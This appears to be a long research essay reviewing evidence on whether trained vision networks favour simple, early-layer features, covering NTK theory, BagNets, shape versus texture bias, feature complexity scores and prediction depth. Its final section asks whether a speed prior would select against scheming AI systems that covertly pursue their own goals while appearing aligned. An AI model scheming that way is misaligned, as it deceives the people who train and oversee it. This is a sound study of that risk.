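The theoretical explanation for these preferences uses the neural tangent kernel, which measures, for every pair of examples, how much a small training step on one changes the network's output for the other. In an extremely wide network, these values barely change during training, so they determine from the start what the network will learn quickly. If pictures with water in the background have high values with one another, a step on any of them moves the output for all of them in the same direction, and the network soon separates them from the rest.

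The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns of outputs across the examples that training learns independently of one another. Each has an eigenvalue λ that sets its speed. With a squared-error loss and a learning rate η, the error that remains in a pattern after time t is

error(t) = error(0) × e^(−ηλt)

By the time one pattern has lost half of its error, a pattern with ten times the eigenvalue has only 0.1% left.

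Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues applied this theory to networks with one hidden layer to calculate how sensitive the learned function is to the strength of each feature. A linear network is equally sensitive to both features, whatever their strengths. A ReLU network is biased towards the feature with the larger product α × μ. By this rule, a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 (μ = 1.04) outweighs a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9 (μ = 1.28) once the shortcut's amplification (α) is about 1.24 times that of the core feature.

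That figure should not be taken too literally. The difference between the two sensitivities appears only in the ninth derivative, so a small change in strength would have a tiny effect. The calculation also replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that examples of the same class hardly vary. With so little variation, both features would predict almost every label correctly, and μ would become a second measure of strength instead of reliability. The theory supports the claim that strength matters, but it is weaker evidence of how much reliability a network will sacrifice for strength.

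Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, also consider the assumption of little variation risky. They study shortcuts that are frequent instead of strong, such as a watery background behind 95% of waterbirds. Their theory covers linear networks and examples that form clusters, where most of the examples belong to clusters defined by the shortcut. Suppose that cluster k contains a share πₖ of the examples, that its centre lies at a distance dₖ from the origin, and that the directions to the centres are at right angles. If V is the average variance within the clusters, the eigenvalue for the direction of cluster k, and the size of the weight that a fully trained network gives to it, are

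λₖ = V + πₖdₖ²

wₖ = πₖdₖ / (V + πₖdₖ²)

The network learns the directions of large clusters first, but whether it still relies on them more at the end of training depends on V, the variance within each cluster. Suppose two clusters contain 95% and 5% of the examples and have centres at a distance of 1. If V is 0, both weights are 1. If V is 1, the weights are 0.49 and 0.05, so the frequent feature has about ten times the influence. A linear network can therefore favour a frequent feature even though amplification hardly biases it. Minimum depth cannot explain this preference, because a linear network has no nonlinear layers, so every feature it can learn has a minimum depth of zero.

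To extend this to real networks, Lim and colleagues define availability as how closely a labelling of the examples aligns with the kernel's top eigenfunctions. In a pretrained ResNet-18, shortcut labels for bird pictures and celebrity faces had higher availability than the true labels. But the researchers chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's own predictions on test images, so some agreement was to be expected.

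Their test with handwritten digits avoids this problem. They put a square patch in the corner of most images of the digits 0 to 4 and a few images of the digits 5 to 9. As the patch grew from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels, its availability in a two-layer ReLU network increased. A linear rule can detect a corner patch of any of these sizes, so again only the strength changed.

### Many layers with a narrow view

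In ordinary convolutional networks, receptive fields grow with depth, so a feature that becomes readable late may need either more steps of computation or a larger receptive field. How fast they grow depends on the architecture. With 3 × 3 kernels that move one pixel at a time, each layer adds two pixels to the receptive field's width, so a unit needs 64 layers to cover a shape 128 pixels wide. AlexNet's larger kernels and strides cover it in four convolutions, and a single kernel 128 pixels wide would cover it in one. A unit that covers the shape cannot necessarily recognise it, but much of the depth in a convolutional network may serve only to combine information from distant pixels.

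BagNets separate the number of computation steps from the size of the image region each unit sees. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built them by replacing most of the 3 × 3 convolutions in ResNet-50 with 1 × 1 convolutions. A 1 × 1 kernel combines the channels at one position, so it doesn't enlarge the receptive field. The network keeps nearly all its nonlinear steps, but its last convolutional units see patches only 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A linear classifier scores every patch, and the network averages the scores over the image. With 17-pixel patches, the correct ImageNet category was among the five best guesses for 80.5% of images, about the same as for AlexNet. Many steps of computation on small patches are therefore enough for a good deal of object recognition.

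Many steps of computation are not enough for learning shape well. When Hermann and colleagues trained networks on Navon figures, BagNet-17 did worse on the large letter than on the small ones, while AlexNet, which has far fewer layers but a much larger receptive field, did not. If shape were hard because it needs many steps, the deeper network should have had the advantage. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because a BagNet also lacks any nonlinear layer that combines patches, but it shows that depth within small patches cannot replace a large receptive field.

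Islam and colleagues estimated how many of the 2,048 units in the last stage of BagNets and ResNets encode shape and texture:

| Network | Layers | What one unit can see | Shape units | Texture units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | about 50 | 9 pixels | 276 | 841 |
| BagNet-17 | about 50 | 17 pixels | 278 | 839 |
| BagNet-33 | about 50 | 33 pixels | 284 | 825 |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | whole image | 349 | 692 |
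| ResNet-101 | 101 | whole image | 365 | 667 |
| ResNet-152 | 152 | whole image | 371 | 661 |

Widening the receptive field from 33 pixels to the whole image adds 65 shape units, while tripling the number of layers adds only 22. The extra steps may not account for all 22, since Islam and colleagues suggest that deeper networks also have larger effective receptive fields. The three BagNets differ by only eight units, which would make sense if most of the useful shape information in these photographs extends over more than 33 pixels. These estimates are useful for comparing networks but are not literal counts.

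Real networks differ in how much they use their wider view. Brendel and Bethge blanked out separate patches of an image, one at a time and all together. If a network only adds up local evidence, the effect of blanking out all the patches together equals the sum of their separate effects. This was nearly true of VGG-16 for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks departed further from it. In standard networks, depth therefore tends to increase together with the use of relations between distant parts of an image, so we cannot tell by comparing their layers alone which of the two makes shape readable.

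### Colour, texture and shape compared

Colour fits the idea that easy features need few steps, since it can be computed from the pixels of a Trifeature image with a linear rule. But colour would also be the easiest feature if ease depended on signal strength, because it changes every pixel of the object in the same direction, or on spatial reach, because any small patch of the object reveals it. The fact that colour is easiest is therefore poor evidence for any one of these explanations over the others.

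Comparing texture with shape is a better test. In the Trifeature images, a first-layer unit in AlexNet can cover enough of a texture to identify it, but only units in much later layers can cover a whole shape. If ease depended only on minimum depth or spatial reach, texture should rank as easier than shape. But shape ranked as easier, both in untrained networks and when the two features competed.

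Signal strength might explain it. A filled outline changes the image over a large, continuous area, and the change survives pooling and blurring, whereas the light and dark parts of a fine texture partly cancel when a network averages over them. Nobody appears to have measured the strength of the two features in these images. One way to test the explanation would be to raise the contrast of the textures without changing their patterns, which would leave the reach and the number of steps required the same.

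The area of the image that each unit covers still matters when the classifier reads only a small patch of a layer. Probes that read a whole layer could recover shape from AlexNet's early layers, but read-outs limited to small patches produced poor silhouettes from ResNet-50's early stages. Both used layers only a few steps from the input, so the number of steps is unlikely to explain the difference.

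The number of steps probably matters more for naming things. Texture categories such as "woven" become easier to read from deeper layers, although their patterns are often small enough for earlier units to cover. Object categories also became much easier to read between the fourth and fifth stages of ResNet-50, while silhouettes did not. The read-out at the fourth stage could already use patches large enough to contain many of the objects, so covering more of the image is unlikely to explain the whole gain. The fifth stage also has twice as many channels, which may explain part of it. The rest would come from the additional layers, which group objects that look different under the same name.

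## Do trained networks lean on features computed early, and is that a preference for speed?

ResNet-50 relies most on features that a linear probe can already read from its early layers. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) found this in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* by scoring 10,000 features of one network trained on ImageNet. They also report that the most important features became readable at earlier layers as training proceeded, which they compare to a search for short and fast programs. The comparison is doubtful because ResNet-50 runs all its layers on every image, so computing a feature early saves no time.

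### A complexity score for 10,000 features

Most experiments with probes use labels that the experimenters chose in advance, such as "red" or "triangle". Fel and colleagues extracted features from the network itself. They started from the penultimate layer, whose 2,048 activations go to the final classifier. A layer can represent more features than it has units if each feature has its own pattern of activity across several units. To find such patterns, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the activations for every image as a sum of patterns from one shared dictionary:

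activations ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₖdₖ

Each d is a pattern, and the z in front of it is that pattern's strength in the image; z cannot be negative. The dictionary has 10,000 patterns, ten for each ImageNet category. When these sums replaced the real activations, over 99% of the network's predictions stayed the same, so the dictionary leaves out little that affects them.

A feature in this study is one of the numbers z. To measure how well a linear probe can predict it from a given layer, Fel and colleagues used V-information, where V stands for a class of predictors:

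V-information = H_V(z) − H_V(z | h)

The first term is the lowest average of −log(probability) that a predictor in the class can reach without seeing the layer. The second is the same quantity when the predictor sees the layer's activations h. If the class contains every possible function, the difference is the ordinary Shannon information. Encrypting a photograph leaves its Shannon information unchanged, because anyone with the key can recover the picture. But a linear probe could extract almost nothing from the encrypted version, so its V-information would be close to zero.

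Fel and colleagues used linear probes whose prediction is a normal distribution with a fixed variance of ½. With that variance, −log(probability) is the squared error plus a constant. Without the layer, the best guess is the feature's average value, and the mean squared error is the feature's variance. With the layer, the error is the part of the variance that the probe cannot explain. Subtracting one from the other gives

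V-information = Var(z) × R²

where R² is the share of the feature's variance that the probe explains. The complexity score is one minus the average over all n layers:

K = 1 − (1/n) × Σ V-information at layer ℓ

Scores fell between 0 and 1, and a high score means a complex feature. (One sentence in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formula and the appendix are clear.)

The following numbers are invented. They show the V-information of five features in a network with five layers, and the score that results:

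| Invented feature | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue sky | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Whiskers | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Readable early, then hidden until the end | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Gradually more readable | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Blue sky with half the variance | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

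The blue-sky and whisker features behave as the name "complexity" suggests, but the rest of the table shows two ways the score can mislead. A feature that is readable from the start but hidden in the middle layers gets the same score as one that builds up gradually, because the score is an average over layers and so depends on how long a feature stays readable as well as how early it appears. Halving the variance of the blue-sky feature also raises its score from 0.08 to 0.54, although the probes explain the same share of that variance at every layer.

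Fel and colleagues expect most features to have a variance of around 1, because the network's activations are centred and scaled. If so, variance would matter little. But they do not report the variances, and a pattern that occurs in only one category of image may vary much less across the dataset than one that occurs in all categories.

The score also assumes that each layer presents the feature in the best possible form for a linear probe. The striped images discussed earlier violate this assumption, because a linear probe cannot read their orientation until a ReLU has acted. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that the score overestimates complexity in such cases. It is best understood as an averaged version of readout depth in one trained network. It does not measure minimum depth, since another network might compute the same feature in fewer layers.

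### Simple and complex features in ResNet-50

To interpret the complexity scores, Fel and colleagues grouped the 10,000 features into 150 clusters and examined 30 that covered the whole range. The simple clusters included grass, sky, sea, lines, watermarks and the blur behind a subject in focus. Those in the middle included trademarks, signs of low image quality, and many features related to people, although ImageNet has no category for people in general. The most complex included ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs.

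This order fits the evidence that colour is easy, but it doesn't explain why whiskers are hard. Whiskers and insect legs are long, so recognising them may require information from distant pixels. They are also thin, which makes them a weak signal, and they appear in few kinds of photograph. Any of these properties could make a probe succeed only at a later layer, even if recognising whiskers doesn't take many steps of computation.

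A feature can reach the next residual block through the shortcut or through the convolutions that compute the correction. Fel and colleagues compared the two routes for the 100 simplest and the 100 most complex features. They used centred kernel alignment, which measures whether images that are similar in one set of activations are also similar in another.

For the simple features, the shortcut already carried nearly all the information after the third block, and later blocks changed it little. The complex features built up gradually along both routes. A second experiment, which used a different ResNet-50, a different dictionary and V-information instead of kernel alignment, gave broadly similar results.

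Part of this result follows from how the researchers chose the features. A feature has a low score because probes can read it from many layers, so it must be present early. Less obviously, later blocks mostly leave it unchanged, though they could have recomputed it or replaced it with a version better suited to the classifier.

### Importance

The final classifier is linear, which makes it possible to calculate how much each feature contributes to the score of a category. If w is the weight that connects a feature to that score, its importance is

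importance = average of |w × z|

The absolute value matters because some features work by lowering the score of a category. Most of these inhibitory features were simple.

After the first of 90 passes through the training images (epochs), a feature's importance had no clear relation to its complexity. By the end of training, the most important features tended to be simple. Unlike probing, importance measures how much the network's own classifier uses each feature. In that sense, ResNet-50 relies on features it computes early.

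Feature frequency may explain some of the trend. Suppose a feature has the value 1 in a share p of images and 0 in the rest. Its importance is p × |w| and its variance is p × (1 − p). With w fixed, raising p from 1% to 10% increases importance tenfold and variance about ninefold. A common feature can therefore look both more important and simpler than a rare one, even if the classifier gives them equal weight and probes decode them equally well. Fel and colleagues note that frequent features tend to be more important.

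Two of their results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. The formulas are the same at every epoch, but the trend was absent after the first epoch. Adding random noise to the images also changed complex features more than simple ones. If features were complex only because their values varied less, we would expect noise to change them less too.

Complex features still matter as a group. When Fel and colleagues removed them from the network, starting with the most complex, accuracy fell noticeably. They call these "support features" because each contributes little but the network needs many of them. Animal features tended to be complex, perhaps because ImageNet contains many similar breeds and species that only fine details can separate.

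### Do important features move towards the input?

Fel and colleagues also measured feature complexity throughout training. The average across all features rose quickly and then levelled off, but complexity among the most important 1% fell as training continued. They compare this to sedimentation, with the most important features settling into the early layers and later ones building on them.

However, each epoch has its own set of 10,000 extracted features, so the top 1% at epoch 10 need not contain the same features as the top 1% at epoch 90. The average complexity of the most important features could have fallen because individual features became readable at earlier layers, or because the classifier shifted its weight from complex features to simple ones without any feature becoming readable earlier. To distinguish these explanations, one could follow the 100 most important features at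 an early epoch through to the end of training.

The score is also least reliable at the start. Fel and colleagues say features in early layers are clearly not yet in the best form for a linear probe. Some of the later decline may therefore come from layers turning information they already had into a form a linear probe can read. This real change in the network makes the feature readable earlier, but it doesn't mean the feature has become simpler to compute.

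Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, did follow individual features, though in transformers. At many points during training, they fitted a sparse autoencoder to each layer, which is a small network that describes the layer's activations with a large set of features, only a few of them active for any one image. They counted two features from different layers or epochs as similar if ranking the images by response strength gave a similar order for both. They could then see which layer a given feature was most detectable in, and whether it became most detectable in a different layer as training went on.

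Features moved towards earlier layers more often than towards deeper ones. Most of the movement occurred early in training, and dataset size made little difference to most of the measures. This supports the idea that features can migrate towards the input. It is weaker support for sedimentation in ResNet-50, because Järve and colleagues did not test whether the important features moved more than the rest. They also tracked the layer where a feature was most detectable, which may be several layers after the first one where a probe can read it.

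### Shape is read late but learned early

If simple features come first and complex ones later, the order of layers should resemble the order of training. Fel and colleagues tested this with a second score. They took the 10,000 features of the finished network and measured how well a linear probe could read each one from the penultimate layer at earlier epochs:

Λ = 1 − average V-information over epochs

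A high Λ means that the feature became readable late in training. The correlation between Λ and complexity was close to 0.5, so complex features tended to become readable later, but each score accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other. Differences in variance between features could also have inflated the correlation, because a low-variance feature scores high on both measures.

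Shape is an exception to the general order. Islam and colleagues, whose read-outs drew silhouettes best from the last two stages of ResNet-50, also repeated the test every five epochs during training on ImageNet, each time training a new read-out on the frozen last stage. After 10 of the 90 epochs, the silhouette score was 77.1, or 97.1% of the final 79.4. From this they conclude that the network learns most of its shape information in the first few epochs. For read-outs that also had to name the object at each pixel, the score after 10 epochs was 52.9, or 88.2% of the final 60.0.

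These percentages overstate how much the network had learned, because they count what a read-out can do with random weights. The final scores are close to those of the read-out with three convolutional layers, which reached 58.0 for silhouettes and 6.0 for labelled objects on an untrained network. Measured from these baselines, the network had made the following share of its progress by epoch 10:

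silhouettes: (77.1 − 58.0) / (79.4 − 58.0) = 89%

labelled objects: (52.9 − 6.0) / (60.0 − 6.0) = 87%

Most of the progress still came early, but the apparent gap between the two tasks nearly disappears. This removes most of the evidence that the network learns silhouettes before it learns to label them.

A property can therefore be most readable in late layers and still be among the first things a network learns. This is consistent with the correlation Fel and colleagues found, because they asked when the particular features of the finished network became readable, while Islam and colleagues allowed each read-out to use whatever features served the task at that epoch. A network may have a usable description of silhouettes by epoch 10, even if the features that make up that description keep changing over the other 80 epochs.

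Counting units suggests a different timing. In the last stage, the estimated share of units representing shape kept growing during training, while the share representing texture fell. In the fourth stage, the share representing shape grew only slightly.

Iwase, Takahashi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias*, used the same estimate and found that the share of shape units does not always rise steadily. They took an 18-layer ResNet pretrained on ImageNet and trained it on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels deliberately wrong. The test error fell, rose as the network began to fit the wrong labels, and then fell again. The share of shape units fell and rose with the error, with a correlation of 0.90 up to epoch 12 and 0.77 from then until epoch 41. After that there was no correlation.

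The link to test error does not hold in every setting. The correlation over the first two phases was −0.56 with 60% of the labels wrong, and only 0.13 with CIFAR-100. When all the labels were correct, the shares for shape and texture still rose and fell, but the test error did not. The estimated balance between shape and texture can therefore reverse during training, and a single early checkpoint may poorly predict the final balance.

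### Easy images and misleading features

Difficulty can also be a property of an image. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) measure it by prediction depth. At each layer, they find the 30 training images whose activations are most similar to the image's and take the most common label among them. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this label always matches the network's final answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

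Typical examples of a category had low prediction depths, while confusing or mislabelled ones had high depths. Prediction depth was consistent across random starting weights and, to a lesser extent, across architectures. The networks were also more likely to classify images with low prediction depths correctly, and on average learned them earlier in training.

Prediction depth does not measure how many layers a feature needs. Nearest neighbours can miss a faint feature that a linear probe can decode, as they often did with shape in AlexNet's pool3. An image whose category depends on a faint feature could therefore have a high prediction depth even if the feature was present in an early layer.

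Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, applied the measure to misleading features, which predict the label in training but not afterwards. They argue that such a feature does harm only if it is easier for the network than the intended one. Their test used an 18-layer ResNet and pairs of pictures stacked on top of each other, as in the experiments by Shah and colleagues. Both halves always predicted the label during training. Afterwards, the researchers blanked out the misleading top half and measured accuracy on the bottom half alone, where guessing would give 50%. The numbers in brackets are average prediction depths:

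| Misleading half | Intended half | Accuracy on the intended half alone |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 98.95% |
| Handwritten digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.75% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.30% |
| Handwritten digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50.48% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | Handwritten digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
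| Japanese characters, one class with a white patch (1.1) | Handwritten digits (2.2) | 68.78% |

The network still classified the intended half on its own almost perfectly when the misleading half had the higher prediction depth. When the misleading half had the lower depth, accuracy fell to about 50% in two pairs and 69% in the third, so the network had relied on the misleading half entirely or in large part. It relied on digits instead of clothing or Japanese characters, but relied less on digits when they were paired with a white patch of 5 × 5 pixels. The result with the patch varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

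Prediction depth could serve as an early warning. In all of Murali and colleagues' experiments, a cluster of images with unusually low depths revealed the misleading feature within two epochs, while accuracy alone did not. But the table cannot show that networks relied on the digits because they need fewer steps, since digits also vary less than photographs and contrast more strongly with their background. Murali and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that a dataset with a lower average prediction depth has more V-information about its labels. That result treats depth as a sign of how easily a network can extract the label, whatever the reason.

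Baldock and colleagues consider their findings consistent with the layers nearest the input settling first. Järve and colleagues, however, found that the deeper layers of vision transformers stabilised earlier and more strongly. The two studies measured different things in different architectures, but the conflict is a reason not to assume that layers always settle in order from first to last.

### The comparison with Levin search

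Fel and colleagues suggest that ResNet-50 behaves like a Levin search, which looks for programs that are both short and fast. The idea builds on Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. No algorithm can calculate this length in general. Leonid Levin's version adds a charge for running time and can be calculated:

Levin complexity = smallest value of (program length in bits + log₂ of running time)

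Suppose one program is 20 bits long and takes 1,024 steps, while another is 25 bits long and takes 16. The first is simpler by Kolmogorov's measure, which counts only length. Levin's measure adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps, which makes the second simpler, with a total of 25 + 4 = 29 against 20 + 10 = 30.

The search adds progressively longer programs to a list and runs them all one step at a time, stopping when one produces the right output. Short programs join the list sooner and fast ones finish sooner, so the search tends to find programs that are both short and fast. In the comparison, when an important feature becomes readable at an earlier layer, it is as if the network had replaced a program with a faster one.

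ResNet-50 performs the same operations on every image. If a feature is complete after the third block, the remaining 13 blocks still run, and the network produces its answer no sooner. Running time is therefore the same for every setting of the weights, so the time term in Levin's formula cannot favour one setting over another. The training loss doesn't penalise the use of late layers either.

Program length is a more promising part of the analogy, though it is hard to apply. The number of weights is fixed, but a feature that needs only a few layers might leave more weights free or allow them to be smaller, and weight decay could favour such a solution. Fel and colleagues did not vary weight decay or the learning-rate schedule, and they name both as factors that future work should examine.

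Other evidence also suggests that networks with more layers than they need solve the task in their early layers. Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained fully connected and convolutional networks of different depths with weight decay. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each category and assigned each training image to the category with the nearest average. They define a network's effective depth as the first layer where this method classifies almost all the training images correctly.

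Once the networks were deep enough, they all had roughly the same effective depth. Those with many spare layers separated the categories well before the last layer, though they could have done so only there. This looks like a preference for shallow solutions, but it saves no time, since the spare layers still run. Galanti and colleagues add that the effective depth is not necessarily the lowest possible. A search for the fastest solution should have found the lowest depth.

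Important features may appear early because more of the network can then use them. If colour is available after the third block, all the later blocks can combine it with other information and use their own convolutions to compute something else. Such a network may classify more images correctly, which would lower the training loss. This explanation doesn't require a preference for speed, and it is close to Fel and colleagues' suggestion that the network builds on its early features.

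Another explanation is that early layers can learn these features easily. Because of the shortcuts, the representation that reaches the classifier is roughly a sum:

final representation ≈ x₀ + F₁ + F₂ + … + F₁₆

Here x₀ is the input to the first block and each F is the correction that one block adds. The sum is approximate because there are ReLUs and changes of grid size between blocks. When a training step strengthens a feature that the classifier uses heavily, it can adjust every block that can contribute to that feature. Early blocks can contribute to a colour feature, but probably not to one for whiskers, which may need a wider view of the image. Over many steps, an important feature that early blocks can compute would therefore become readable there. Common features would have a further advantage, since more of the training images would push the weights in the same direction.

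Experiments could separate these explanations from a preference for speed. Baldock and colleagues mention early-exit networks, which can stop before the last layer when an image is easy, so early features save time. One could train two copies of such a network, one with a penalty for every layer it uses and one without, and compare how far the important features move. If they moved equally far in both, speed would not be the cause. Training matched networks with and without shortcuts would test whether the direct route to the early blocks is responsible.

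### Speed and scheming

A similar argument from speed appears in the debate about whether training could produce a schemer, an AI system that covertly pursues its own goals while appearing aligned. *Deception I ain't got time for that* argues that a preference for fast programs would count against schemers, because they use some of their limited computation to misbehave. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, estimates how much computation scheming takes. Suppose a network can perform just under 10,000 steps in sequence on each input, and needs at least ten to work out that doing well in training would serve its long-term goal. That uses about 0.1% of the computation it could have used for the task. A schemer's goal might be simpler to represent than the one its developers intended, but Carlsmith estimates that this would save no more than 0.0001% of the parameters. Carlsmith therefore expects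 the extra computation to matter more than the saving in parameters, but allows that both could be too small to affect the outcome of training.

Evidence from image networks gives this argument little support. Their important features tend to be readable early, but those features may also be more common or easier to learn, and none of the experiments isolates the effect of a 0.1% difference in computation. ResNet-50 also keeps many complex features that improve its accuracy, so training does not remove late computation merely because it is late. In a network with a fixed number of layers, extra reasoning takes no extra time and would be a disadvantage only if it used capacity that the task needed. Time does matter for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer, since developers can penalise long answers. Even there, *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried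 about scheming* doubts that speed matters for models like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and gives a 75% chance that a mild length penalty would fail to train scheming out of a model that started with it. It attributes the lack of visible scheming in such models mainly to other causes, such as the mostly benign human text that shaped their reasoning. The earlier *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* also called it unclear how directly a preference for fast programs carries over to neural networks.
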